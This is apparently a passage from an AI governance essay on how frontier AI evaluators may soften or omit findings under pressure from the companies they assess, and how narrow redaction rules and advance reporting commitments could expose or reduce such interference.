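The best evidence that evaluators soften their reports comes from METR, which ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that wanting to keep good relations with the companies affected the design of the exercise and some of METR's judgement calls, and that METR left out some unflattering claims. An evaluator that needs the company's money probably feels this pressure more than METR, which has independent funding and a reputation for rigour.

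Supporters of the new agreements can reply that a published, narrow redaction rule exposes interference. This is partly right, but it depends heavily on how narrow the rule is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one report in five rests on evidence that would embarrass the company. If the company may remove anything non-public, it might cut heavily into 80% of those reports and 60% of the others, because nearly all reports contain trade secrets. A reader who learns of heavy cuts should then raise her estimate that the evidence was embarrassing from 20% to only 25%. Under a narrow rule, the company might cut heavily into 40% of the embarrassing reports and 5% of the rest. Her estimate would then rise to 67%, and the company would have a strong reason not to interfere with the report.

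Anthropic's cuts to the November report resemble the first situation. Readers know that the company removed a great deal, but few can tell what the cuts mean. The narrower categories in the October announcement should make future cuts more informative, if Anthropic keeps to them even when a report contains something it strongly wants to hide.

Redaction rules cannot reveal what an evaluator decides not to write, because the company has nothing to redact. The pilot report stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A reader who checked only that statement would have seen little sign of influence, although METR had already dropped some claims to avoid conflict. Evaluators are more tempted to hold back in this way when their access can end at any time.

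As with the government institutes, a legal right of access would reduce the temptation most. Short of that, evaluators can commit in advance to what they will report and when. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed building assessments around specific safety claims by the developer, which the evaluator would verify or falsify. An evaluator who has promised a verdict on each claim cannot omit one without readers noticing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter. Readers will ask why a quarterly report is missing, whereas an evaluator with no deadline can delay an awkward finding unnoticed.
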